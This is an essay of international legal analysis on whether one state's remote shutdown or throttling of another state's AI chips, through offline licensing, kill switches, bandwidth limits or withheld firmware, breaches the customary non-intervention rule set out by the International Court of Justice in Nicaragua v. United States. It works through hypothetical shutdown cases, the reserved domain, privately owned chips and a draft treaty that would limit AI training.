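# Remote Shutdown of Another State's AI Compute and the Rule Against Intervention

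## Remote chip shutdown and the Nicaragua test

A remote shutdown disables or slows AI chips in another country by sending a signal or by withholding an authorisation or update. These chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), are the data-centre processors on which companies and governments train and run large AI models. Few firms can make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Nvidia (American) for chip design, TSMC (Taiwanese) for fabrication and ASML (Dutch) for manufacturing equipment. A country that wants to build AI at scale therefore usually relies on foreign-designed hardware, and a government with power over the designer may be able to stop that hardware from working.

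The rule of international law closest to such an act is the non-intervention rule, which forbids a state to interfere coercively in another state's internal or external affairs. It is customary law, so it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty on the subject. Lawyers still start from the test that the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, set out in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). Under that test, an intervention is prohibited if it puts coercive pressure on a state over a matter that the state may decide freely. The case concerned guerrillas and sea mines. It is much less settled whether the test also applies to a government that switches off another country's data centres, or threatens to, and the answer depends partly on how the switch works.

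### How a shutdown could work

Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a review of twenty mechanisms for controlling AI hardware, describes a version proposed by the researcher James Petrie. The maker places small security blocks across the chip, each controlling logic that the chip needs to compute. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To refill it, the chip generates a single-use random number, and the licence issuer sends back a licence signed with a secret key. The block checks the signature using the matching public key, which is permanently stored in the chip's memory at the factory, and refills the allowance if the signature is valid. The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. If no new licence arrives, the allowance runs out and the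 blocks disable the logic they control.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use under 400 million, about half of one per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip. The blocks are physically vulnerable because they lie exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Ansari contrasts this with a design in which one "guarantee processor" inside a sealed enclosure watches everything that passes in and out of the chip. Engineers could protect that more easily, but an attacker who broke it would defeat the whole system, and nobody has published how much the constant checking would slow the chip.

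A licensed chip stops working once it has used up its current licence, so the issuer can shut it down by withholding a new one, without sending a kill command. A government accused of switching off a neighbour's data centre could then reply that it had merely declined to renew a permission.

A state may also prefer to slow the chips. Training a leading AI model requires thousands of chips connected by very fast links, and O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted connections between chips that could limit how many of them work as one machine. Other proposals would cap a chip's calculation rate or the bandwidth of its links. Such limits appeal to the state in control because they are precise. A hospital could keep running a diagnostic model on eight chips while a national laboratory could no longer use its eight thousand chips as a group.

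The crudest method is to withhold software. A GPU depends on firmware (the low-level code that starts and controls the device) and on drivers and libraries that the maker keeps up to date. If the maker stops supplying them, installed chips usually keep running, but they gradually become less useful as security holes go unpatched and new AI software appears that the old drivers do not support. The effect is sudden only if the maker has designed the firmware to expire, which makes this method much the same as offline licensing.

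*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a shutdown, who may not be the technology's developer or owner. In a cross-border shutdown, this would probably be a chip maker, a licence issuer or a cloud company acting on a government's orders. The paper also notes that a shutdown can target anything from one chip to an entire data centre, and that broader action causes more collateral disruption.

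### What exists in December 2026

Any vendor could stop updates now with existing technology, but licence-locked AI chips are still a research project. Ansari grades mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The licensing design relies on on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, and Ansari places this in the tier that "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Enforcement built into hardware is among the least mature mechanisms in the review. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take 4 more years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A maker could shorten this by using the counters that already track operations and data traffic on the H100, and adding logic that sets a ceiling on them.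 But engineers built those counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them, so they would offer weak protection against a determined state.

Nvidia says it has built no such lock. In August 2025, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that hackers would exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign buyers who fear a kill switch may buy elsewhere. Still, the denial is consistent with Ansari's finding that the hardware is not ready. A government that wanted to shut down another country's compute today would have to use software, servicing or cloud access.

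Chip tracking does exist. In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported on 30 November that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will make it mandatory for "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPU capacity, outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server telemetry and communication delays. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 kilometres from the machine that queried it. Knowing where a chip is differs from being able to stop it, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location data could offer a way to deactivate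 chips that turn up in countries under export controls.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is a tracking measure. As drafted, it would require a mechanism to track advanced AI chips through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible, though they never put this in writing.

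On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was on its way into a bill that Congress passes every year, but it was not law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, which falls short of a power to turn them off. A companion bill, the MATCH Act, is closer to withholding support, because companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted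 chip-making tools in China.

Proposals for shutdown powers are further along than the hardware to carry them out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, three include offline licensing through firmware, and five include limits on bandwidth or delay between chips. Feldgoise and colleagues report that US policymakers have proposed mandatory kill switches for AI systems involved in hazardous incidents, and that some of the proposals would let officials order their use. A company that can cut off a dangerous customer at home can often cut off one abroad too.

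### The case against the United States

Nicaragua's Sandinista government came to power in a revolution in 1979. The United States accused it of sending arms to rebels in El Salvador, and from 1981 gave money, training, weapons, intelligence and logistical support to the contras, armed groups fighting to overthrow the Sandinistas. In early 1984 the United States also mined Nicaraguan waters without warning ships, and it was responsible for attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base. Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice that year. The United States lost its challenge to the Court's jurisdiction and took no part in the proceedings on the merits.

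The United States claimed that it was acting in collective self-defence, helping El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against armed attack by Nicaragua. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice rejected that defence by twelve votes to three. It held that supplying arms to another country's opposition is not an armed attack, and found that El Salvador had declared itself the victim of one only long after the American operations began.

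When the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction decades earlier, it had excluded certain disputes arising under multilateral treaties. That reservation kept the Court from applying the United Nations Charter, so the judges had to decide most of the case on customary law. The rule they set out therefore does not depend on what any particular treaty covers, which makes it useful for remote chip shutdown, a problem no treaty foresaw.

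The International Court of Justice held that the United States used force when it laid mines, attacked ports, and armed and trained the contras. It held that the "mere supply of funds" to the contras was an intervention in Nicaragua's affairs but not a use of force. The non-intervention rule therefore covers some conduct that the ban on force does not. Any argument that the rule covers a chip shutdown has to start there, since a shutdown normally breaks nothing and hurts nobody directly. This part of the judgment offers limited support for that argument, however, because the money went to an army, so even the mildest act the Court condemned contributed to violence.

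Nicaragua also argued that the United States wanted to overthrow its government. President Reagan denied this in a report to Congress in April 1985, but wrote that American policy had "consistently sought to achieve changes in Nicaraguan government policy and behavior". The Court found that it did not need to decide whether the United States sought an overthrow. It was enough that the United States meant to use the contras to coerce Nicaragua on matters that were Nicaragua's to decide, and that the contras themselves meant to overthrow the government. A state can therefore break the rule while seeking much less than the overthrow of a government.

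The Court held that strictly humanitarian aid to people in another country is not intervention, provided that it goes without discrimination to everyone in need and not only to the contras and their dependants. It also declined to find that the American economic measures against Nicaragua breached the rule against intervention.

### How the Court drew the rule from custom

Customary international law arises from state practice combined with opinio juris, a state's expressed belief that the law requires or permits what it does. Practice alone is not enough, since states do many things out of habit or convenience. In Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice took this test from its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, which called for both "a settled practice" and a sense of legal obligation.

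State practice seems at first to give the non-intervention rule little support. States often interfere in each other's affairs, and the Court acknowledged that breaches were "not infrequent". The United Nations Charter also does not spell out the rule as one between states. In paragraphs 202 to 209 of the judgment, the Court therefore looked at what governments had said in formal settings and how they had defended themselves when they interfered.

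The most important formal statement was the Friendly Relations Declaration, General Assembly resolution 2625 of 1970. The Assembly adopted it by consensus as a statement of the principles of international law, with support from Western governments that had opposed other resolutions on intervention. Resolution 2131 of 1965 had contained much the same language. The United States had voted for it, but had added that it saw only "a statement of political intention" and no formulation of law. In 1970 the United States entered no such reservation, although the Assembly described the contents as "basic principles" of international law. The judges read the lack of a reservation as acceptance. They also found support elsewhere, including in an American reservation to the Montevideo Convention of 1933 that opposed interference in other nations' affairs, and in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

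The Declaration covers more than the facts of Nicaragua. It forbids a state to coerce another, by economic, political or any other means, into granting it advantages and accepting "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights". Those words could describe a threat to switch off chips well, but the difficulty is that the Declaration does not explain what "coerce" means.

The Court reasoned that a breach weakens a customary rule only if the state responsible claims a right to act as it did and other states come to share that claim. American officials had justified intervening in other countries on grounds such as those countries' ideology, armaments or foreign policy, but the Court treated these as statements of policy. The United States' only legal justification was self-defence, an established exception, and it had never asserted a new right to support a foreign opposition. The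 Court concluded that no such general right existed.

A weakness of this method is that a rule can survive almost any amount of disobedience so long as governments are careful about their excuses. Because there is so little state practice on chip shutdown, the method also gives great weight to what governments say. A government that cuts off technology and calls the act a lawful exercise of export policy creates evidence about the law. A government that complains about the cutoff also creates evidence, whether it calls the cutoff coercion or avoids the word.

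### Two elements and a missing definition

Under paragraph 205 of the judgment, an intervention is prohibited if it bears on matters that state sovereignty leaves each state "to decide freely", and if it "uses methods of coercion in regard to such choices". The International Court of Justice gave as examples the choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system, and the making of foreign policy. Lawyers use the term reserved domain, or domaine réservé, for the matters on which international law leaves a state some freedom to decide.

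An act breaches the rule only if it is coercive and targets a matter the other state is free to decide. A campaign of public criticism against a neighbour's tax policy concerns a protected matter but is not coercive. Threatening sanctions unless a neighbour stops committing genocide may be severe pressure, but it falls outside the rule because no state is free to commit genocide. An act outside the rule may still violate a treaty, a state's territorial sovereignty or the ban on force, and much of the conduct in Nicaragua broke several rules at once.

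The judges did not define coercion. They called it "the very essence" of prohibited intervention and said it was "particularly obvious" where a state uses force, directly or by supporting armed groups. In the same paragraph, they said they would define only those aspects of the principle relevant to the dispute, which was mainly about armed force. They therefore left open what counts as coercion when no force is used, even though coercion is the element that decides such cases. "Particularly obvious" implies that there are less obvious cases, so the judges did not rule that only force can coerce. But it would be a mistake to assume that they had any of those less obvious cases in mind.

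The Court returned to the non-intervention rule in Congo v. Uganda (2005). Ugandan troops had occupied part of eastern Congo, and Uganda had trained and supplied a rebel movement there. The Court found that this interfered in Congo's internal affairs and its civil war, and that the scale and length of the operation also made it a grave violation of the ban on force. It confirmed that the Friendly Relations Declaration's provisions on assisting armed groups state customary law. It also held that Uganda had broken the non-intervention rule even if it aimed only to secure towns and airports for its perceived security needs, not to topple President Kabila. A government that disables foreign chips will very likely plead security too, and after this ruling, that plea alone looks weak. But the case again involved soldiers and rebels, so the Court did not need to decide what counts as coercion when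 neither is involved.

Legal scholars have since described two forms of coercion. In coercion by demand, a state threatens or inflicts harm so that another state changes a policy. The target can still choose, but one of its options now has much worse consequences. In coercion by loss of control, a state makes no demand but takes away another state's ability to carry out its own choice. The target may not know that anyone has acted against it.

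American support for the contras fits both descriptions. It was a way to press the Sandinistas to change their policies and a way for others to remove them from power. Because the facts of Nicaragua satisfied both accounts, the judgment does not rule on whether either is sufficient alone. Coercion by demand has firmer support in the texts, since the Friendly Relations Declaration refers to obtaining something from the target.

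### Unfriendly acts and answers to a breach

A state might defend a shutdown as retorsion or as a countermeasure. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as ending aid or recalling an ambassador. A state may do it for any reason or none. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits, under certain conditions, in response to another state's breach. The usual conditions are that it targets the responsible state, aims to bring that state back into compliance, is proportionate to the injury and involves no force.

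If a shutdown breaks no legal obligation, it is retorsion, and the state behind it does not have to justify it. If it does break one, the state must point to an earlier unlawful act by the target. The International Court of Justice applied this requirement strictly in *Nicaragua*. It held that even if Nicaragua had intervened in El Salvador, only the victims of that intervention could have taken proportionate countermeasures, and the United States was a third state. A government that disables chips because their owner has wronged someone else would face the same difficulty.

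### Four cases

Four hypothetical shutdowns help separate questions that a real one would raise all at once. State A controls the shutdown, and State B hosts the chips. In each case, A's government orders the shutdown, so it does not matter whether a private company carries it out. B has not consented, either at the time or by agreeing to a shutdown clause when it bought the chips. The two states are at peace, and the Security Council, which can order states to interrupt economic relations and communications with a country, has given no mandate for the shutdown.

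In the Demand case, A tells B to drop a rival supplier of AI hardware or lose the chips it already has. B keeps the supplier, and A carries out the threat. Of the four cases, this is the nearest to coercion by demand, because A sets an explicit condition and harm follows B's refusal. It is unclear, though, whether losing the chips is the kind of harm that coercion requires. A will argue that it is free to choose its customers and that B has lost only a commercial advantage.

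In Denial, B's government is training a large model in a national programme that no treaty forbids. A wants the programme to fail and disables the chips without saying anything, so B's engineers may at first take the failures for faults. Because A makes no demand that B could accept or reject, the case depends on whether loss of control alone can amount to coercion, and on how much control B must lose. Ending a country's ability to train models at all would take away much more control than delaying a training run by a week.

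In Enforcement, A carries out the same silent shutdown as in Denial and causes the same damage. The only difference is that B has joined a treaty that limits AI training, and its programme is over the limit. Because B has promised not to do what A is preventing, it is doubtful whether the programme is still a matter that B may decide freely. If it is not, an element of the Nicaragua test is missing and the shutdown is not an intervention, however coercive it is. If B may still decide freely, A has to defend the shutdown as a countermeasure and meet the conditions for one.

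In the Exit case, B has complied with the same treaty and then lawfully withdraws under its procedure, after which B's chips stop working. They may stop because A sends a signal, or because they need periodic licences that A now declines to issue to a state outside the treaty. B has regained its legal freedom to decide, but its hardware still depends on an arrangement that no longer binds it. A can argue, with some justification, that it sold the chips for use under the treaty and never promised to keep them running outside it.

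## Whether AI policy is a matter each state may decide freely

A shutdown can break the non-intervention rule only if it bears on a matter that State B may decide freely. State A could therefore defeat the claim at the outset by showing that AI policy never was such a matter or no longer is. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice gave a few examples of these matters but did not define their limits, and in 1986 it had no reason to consider data centres. Discussion of those limits goes back to a dispute in the 1920s over who was a French national.

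### The Nationality Decrees

On 8 November 1921, France and the local authorities in Tunis and the French zone of Morocco issued decrees on nationality. Both territories were protectorates, formally separate countries under French control. The decrees gave French nationality to people born in the territory if a parent had also been born there and came under the protectorate's French courts. They covered some British subjects, including families of Maltese origin, and Britain asked for arbitration. France refused, and its prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, replied that questions of nationality were too closely tied to a state's constitution to count as purely legal.

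Britain then turned to the Council of the League of Nations, which could recommend how to settle disputes that threatened a rupture between states. Article 15(8) of the League's Covenant made an exception for disputes over a matter "solely within the domestic jurisdiction" of one party. France invoked the exception, and the Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether it applied.

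In *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a dispute between Britain and France over French nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco was not solely domestic. The Court accepted that nationality was in principle part of the "reserved domain" as the law then stood. But Britain relied on treaties it had made with Morocco in 1856 and Tunis in 1875, which France said had lapsed. The two governments also disagreed about how far a protecting state's powers over nationality extended into a protectorate. Both points had to be resolved under international law. The Court did not decide whether France had the right to issue the decrees.

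Lawyers still cite the opinion for its remark that whether a matter lies solely within a state's jurisdiction is "an essentially relative question", which depends on "the development of international relations". No list of reserved matters is permanent, and states can shorten it by making international law. They have since done so for nationality. *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, a University of Melbourne case summary, cites a 2012 article in which Laura van Waas argued that international law had "moved a long way" since 1923 and now requires states to reduce statelessness and avoid discrimination. States could limit their freedom over AI policy in the same way.

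The Permanent Court also made the answer depend on which state was complaining. France lost the protection of Article 15(8) only against states entitled to invoke the rule that limited it. By the same logic, if State B has promised State C to cap its training runs, that promise alone does not permit State A to pressure B over its training policy.

### Two readings of the reserved domain

In 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice recognised that exclusive jurisdiction could mean two things. In the first sense, a matter is reserved to the state as long as international law, including treaties, leaves the state some choice about it. The Court did not adopt this sense for Article 15(8). It took the words there to mean matters that "are not, in principle, regulated by international law". In this second sense, a matter is no longer reserved once international law governs it, even if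 the state still has much to decide.

The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about AI. State B's police must respect human rights when they use facial recognition, and B's trade agreements may affect which foreign technology it can exclude. On the unregulated reading, State A can argue that these duties make AI an international subject and that B has therefore lost its protection against intervention. On the discretion reading, the duties limit B's AI policy, but B is still free to decide everything within those limits.

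The Permanent Court chose the unregulated reading because Article 15(8) was an exception to the League's broad power to deal with dangerous disputes, and the Court thought it wrong to read an exception extensively. A small reserved domain let the Council discuss more disputes and suggest ways to resolve them. Under the non-intervention rule, a small reserved domain has a much harsher effect, because it leaves one state free to coerce another over matters outside that domain. The Court's reason for letting the Council make recommendations on a subject therefore does not justify letting another state shut down data centres over it.

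The unregulated reading would also protect very little, since international law now touches almost everything a government does. Human rights treaties require genuine elections, so a state's political system would fall outside the reserved domain, although the International Court of Justice put political systems first in its list of matters each state may decide freely. Public health would also fall outside it, because states owe their people duties under the right to health. A right meant to protect patients would then expose their hospitals to foreign coercion. Elsewhere in *Nicaragua*, the Court in effect adopted the discretion reading when it said that domestic policy is for each state alone, provided that it breaks no international obligation.

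The drawback of the discretion reading is that if any remaining choice is enough, nearly every policy qualifies. The first element of the test then excludes little apart from conduct that is already unlawful, so the coercion element has to separate intervention from ordinary hard bargaining. The judges in *Nicaragua* seem to have intended this, since they called coercion the essence of the wrong.

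Some governments describe the reserved domain in words that could narrow it. Denmark's 2023 position on cyber operations refers to matters within a state's "sovereign prerogative". New Zealand refers to "inherently sovereign functions", and Australia uses similar language. Building a national chatbot fits those words less easily than running an election does, so State A could argue that industrial policy on AI is too commercial to be protected. It would then have to explain why the International Court of Justice listed economic systems among the protected matters. Denmark also repeats the Court's list and treats it as open-ended, with the words "include but are not limited to".

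### Four choices about AI

"AI policy" covers many separate decisions, and a court would look at the particular decision that the other state was trying to influence. One such decision is whether to train large models. No generally binding rule of international law limits the size or power of the models a state may build. The closest passage in *Nicaragua* concerns weapons, where the Court held that a state's armaments are subject only to limits the state itself has accepted. It would be odd if states had less freedom over language models than over weapons.

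The Permanent Court thought that a matter could be reserved to one state even though it "may very closely concern the interests of more than one State". So even if State A objects that a powerful model in B endangers everyone, the decision remains B's until B accepts a treaty on the matter, or unless some existing duty forbids the particular programme. The danger gives A a strong reason to negotiate such a treaty. People who expect catastrophic risks from AI may find this rule alarming, and they can fairly criticise it for making no exception for a state that is merely reckless.

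Choosing a supplier is also an internal affair. In a close precedent, the first Trump administration pressed governments around the world, many of them allies, to keep equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. Each country may decide which vendor builds its network, and in general no international obligation requires it to prefer or avoid a particular one. Some states have joined procurement agreements that forbid them to discriminate between foreign bidders on certain contracts, but on the discretion reading, these agreements only narrow the choice.

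The Demand case, in which A tells B to drop a rival supplier of AI hardware, parallels the Huawei dispute but involves chips instead of radio masts. The comparison settles only the first element, whether the matter is one each state may decide freely, and not whether the pressure is coercive.

International law limits how a state may regulate AI but leaves most of the content of regulation to the state. Suppose B requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, and A threatens to stop renewing the licences on B's chips until B repeals the law. Unless a trade agreement forbids such a law, A's demand concerns a matter that B may decide freely. If B's law instead orders companies to help the police track down a persecuted minority, B is not free to adopt it, so a demand for its repeal falls outside the reserved domain.

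The law often requires a result but lets the state choose how to achieve it. B may have a duty to stop its welfare algorithm from discriminating but be free to retrain the algorithm, replace it or go back to human caseworkers. A could then press B to end the discrimination without interfering in a reserved matter. If A insisted that B buy a replacement from one of A's companies, it would be interfering with a choice the law left to B.

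Alliances are the easiest of these choices to classify, because the International Court of Justice expressly listed foreign policy among the matters each state may decide freely. Russia's demand that Ukraine give up joining NATO concerned Ukraine's choice of allies. A demand that B leave a joint computing project with A's rival would likewise concern B's choice of allies.

When a government issues several demands at once, each must be assessed separately. In 2017, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and their partners presented Qatar with thirteen demands. Some concerned matters Qatar was free to decide, such as whether to keep the Al Jazeera television network and a Turkish military base. The demand that Qatar stop supporting terrorist groups fell outside the reserved domain, if the accusation was true, because international law prohibits such support. A government threatening to disable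 chips could similarly combine a lawful complaint about surveillance with demands about trade, and the complaint would not justify the trade demands.

### What governments have claimed

Several recent texts show governments treating AI as a national choice. They are weaker evidence of opinio juris than a formal legal statement, since they mostly concern development and cooperation, but their sponsorship is notable. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a UN General Assembly resolution, encourages states to promote trustworthy AI "while implementing their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks". It also calls on them to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. This combination of national choice and legal limits fits the discretion reading well. According to the United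 Nations, the United States introduced the resolution and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The home country of the leading AI chip designer thus sponsored language that assumes national AI policies differ.

China sponsored the next resolution, in July 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) said that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, and encouraged them to include AI in their national development plans, in line with their own circumstances and priorities. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and US support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

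State B could also quote a passage in which the UN General Assembly worried that "actions inconsistent with international law" might hinder the development of AI. The passage would not help B much, because it covers only conduct that is already unlawful. B would still have to show that the shutdown was unlawful.

Neither resolution is binding, and in both the Assembly called for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms". The resolutions support B's freedom to decide on an AI programme, but they do not suggest that anyone must sell B the hardware to carry it out.

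BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, went further in a July 2025 statement on AI governance. Its leaders supported "the right of all countries" to set their own rules for AI, build research capacity and foster "technological autonomy", and said every country has the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". They also warned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could create new forms of dependence if only a few actors controlled it.

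The statement calls these things rights, which is stronger language than the two UN resolutions use about national AI policy. But the leaders described their text as guidelines, and they asked for access to "critical components" as a matter of international cooperation. The statement is good evidence that these governments think AI policy is theirs to decide, but it does little to show that they believe other states have a legal duty to supply those components.

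By November 2026, the consensus at the United Nations had broken down. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and the European Union. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported 42 abstentions, named Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and said the full Assembly was expected to consider the draft in December. Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, told Kommersant that its supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations.

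EconoTimes described a split over the UN's role in AI discussions. A government can oppose a bigger UN role because it wants to decide for itself, so the split does not show that the 57 states deny national choice in AI.

All four texts leave out military AI, which governments guard more closely than any other kind. For military AI, B would have to rely on older law, including what the International Court of Justice said about armaments.

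### The thing demanded and the thing disabled

Even if a state may decide its AI policy freely, a shutdown involves both the policy that A wants B to change and the activity that A has stopped. The form of coercion determines which of the two must be a matter B may decide freely.

In coercion by demand, the thing demanded must lie in the reserved domain, but the harm can fall on anything, because it is only the means of pressure. Through its long embargo on Cuba, for example, the United States seeks a change in Cuba's form of government, which is for Cuba to decide, and the embargoed goods need not have anything to do with government. (Whether an embargo is coercive is a separate question.) In the Demand case, A's condition concerns B's choice of hardware supplier, so the first element is met even if the disabled chips were only generating advertisements.

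When coercion works by loss of control, there is no demand to test against the reserved domain, so the thing disabled must itself fall within that domain. The standard example is a state that secretly hacks another state's vote count. It demands nothing, but it takes away the victim's ability to run its own election. In Denial, A disables B's national training programme, and B was free to decide whether to have one. If A had quietly disabled chips used only to make advertisements, B's government would not have lost control of anything it was deciding.

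If B has left the treaty, the matter at stake could depend on whether A states a demand. If A says that the chips will restart once B rejoins, it is demanding treaty membership, which is a matter of foreign policy. If A says nothing, B has to show that the activity that stopped was itself a matter B may decide freely, so silence helps A. B will probably make both arguments, since it may not know whether A hopes it will rejoin or simply wants it to have less computing power.

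### When the chips belong to a company

Companies own most AI chips, and this is A's strongest objection. The non-intervention rule protects states. A government that damages a foreign company may breach a contract, a trade agreement or an investment treaty, but it does not intervene against another state merely because the company operates there. If the rule covered every business loss, most tariffs and asset freezes could count as interventions.

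The objection fails in cases of coercion by demand, because governments often put pressure on each other by harming private people. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, after the United States asked for her extradition. China detained two private Canadian citizens and pressed the Canadian government to release her, a demand that concerned the government's handling of an extradition. A state could shut down chips in a private data centre for the same purpose. Harm to their owner counts if it is a means of coercing the state.

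The objection is much stronger in cases of coercion by loss of control, where A makes no demand but disables, for example, a defence cluster, a public health system, a state-backed training programme or a commercial cloud in B. B then has to show that the shutdown took something from the state as well as from the company. The best test is whether the state was relying on the chips to carry out a decision of its own.

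The defence cluster belongs to B's armed forces, who use it to study satellite images and plan supplies. Defence is for B to decide, and the state bears the loss directly rather than through a company. A could still argue that B was using the cluster for something it had no right to do, such as invading a neighbour. That argument would be weaker if the same machines also ran B's air defences, because the shutdown would then remove a lawful capability along with the unlawful one.

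B's health ministry rents a private company's servers to read scans and dispatch ambulances. It hardly matters that the company owns the chips, because the ministry decides how the service works and a shutdown takes that control away. B's position would be weaker if the hospitals were private and the ministry only inspected them, but B could still have a case if it relied on those hospitals to provide the care its laws guarantee.

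States support training programmes to different degrees. Suppose B's parliament votes to create a model in the national language for schools and courts, and pays several companies to train it on their own chips. This is a public decision about culture as well as industry, and a shutdown frustrates it just as much as if B owned the hardware. At the other extreme, a start-up claims the same research tax credit as thousands of other businesses. B has encouraged the start-up's work but has not decided that the model should exist, so losing the model does not frustrate a decision by the state. For programmes in between, it would help to know who set the goal and whether the government commissioned the work or only made it cheaper.

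The commercial cloud rents GPUs to advertisers and app developers. When it stops, its owner and customers lose money and B loses some tax revenue, but B can still carry out all its own policies, so this is B's weakest case. B's case is stronger if the tax authority is also a customer, because the shutdown then also disrupts a state function. A might spare the tax authority by limiting only the links between chips, which would stop only a customer training a very large model. If that customer were training the model that parliament had ordered, B's claim would again be strong.

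The answer for the commercial cloud would change if A attached a demand. If A threatened to keep the cloud offline until B repealed a tax on digital services, the matter at stake would be B's tax policy, and the ownership and use of the chips would no longer matter.

B might also argue that it has chosen to leave AI to private business, and that this choice deserves as much protection as a state programme. This argument has force, because the International Court of Justice protected the choice of an economic system, and it would be strange if a country that nationalised its data centres gained protection that a market economy lacked. Australia's position on cyber operations offers some support, since it treats intervention in the stability of another state's financial system as a breach of the rule, even though private banks make up much of most financial systems.

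The argument is strongest if A disables most of the commercial AI compute in B, because B can then no longer have the kind of AI economy it chose. It is unconvincing if A disables only one company's servers, because by the same reasoning every commercial injury that a foreign government caused in B would be an attack on B's economic system.

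## When a treaty or other legal duty removes that freedom

The non-intervention rule contains no test for whether coercion is justified. Under the Friendly Relations Declaration, no state may intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". Suppose State A disables State B's chips because it sincerely fears that B's next model will get people killed. A court applying *Nicaragua* would ask the same two questions as if A had acted out of commercial rivalry. State A could invoke international law's general excuses, such as necessity and countermeasures, only under strict conditions.

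Governments think some coercion is worthwhile, but the rule makes no exception for it, so they tend to deny that the measures they approve of are coercive. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many states imposed sanctions meant to change Russian policy. Those sanctions are hard to describe as anything other than pressure on Russia's will. If "coercion" means only pressure for bad ends, the term is no use for judging chip shutdowns, because states disagree about which ends are good.

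Recent legal scholarship offers a better answer based on the reserved domain. Since no state is free to break its legal obligations, coercing a state to do what it already has a duty to do is not intervention, however heavy the pressure. Russia has no right to invade Ukraine, so sanctions that aim only to end the invasion do not coerce it on a protected matter. The same reasoning applies when the acting state makes no demand. If one state secretly blocked the social media accounts that another state's army was using to incite genocide, it would take away the army's control over something the army had no right to do. Under this reasoning, A's concern for safety matters only if it corresponds to a legal duty that B owes.

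### A draft treaty to test

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published text that would create such a duty. It contains fifteen draft articles with commentary and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

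Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. That limit is slightly below what developers used to train near-leading models in mid-2025. The limit for further training of existing models would be ten times lower. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

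Two other articles could allow chips to be stopped. Under Article VII, verification could include "remote deactivation capabilities" that let an Executive Council disable chips if it cannot verify compliance. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Article XII would let a single state take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes, against anyone if it has credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. A would not need to prove what B intended, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence.

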